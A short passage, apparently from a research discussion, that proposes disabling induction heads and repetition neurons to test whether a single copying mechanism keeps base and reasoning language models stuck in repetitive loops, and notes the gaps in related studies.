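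If disabling the components helps both models leave loops but the reasoning model still reaches the same impasses, that would support the view that the same mechanism keeps both models in loops. If the reasoning model also starts far fewer loops, including semantic ones, the case for a single mechanism becomes much stronger. If only the base model improves, that would suggest that something else sustains the reasoning loops, but reasoning training might instead have moved the copying to other heads. To check, researchers would have to find the reasoning model's own copying components and disable those too.

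No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest work disables induction heads and repetition neurons in ordinary models, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* notes that these mechanisms are much less understood in reasoning models. The Gemma 4 study edited models that can reason, but it did not include base versions and kept its edits active throughout each output.
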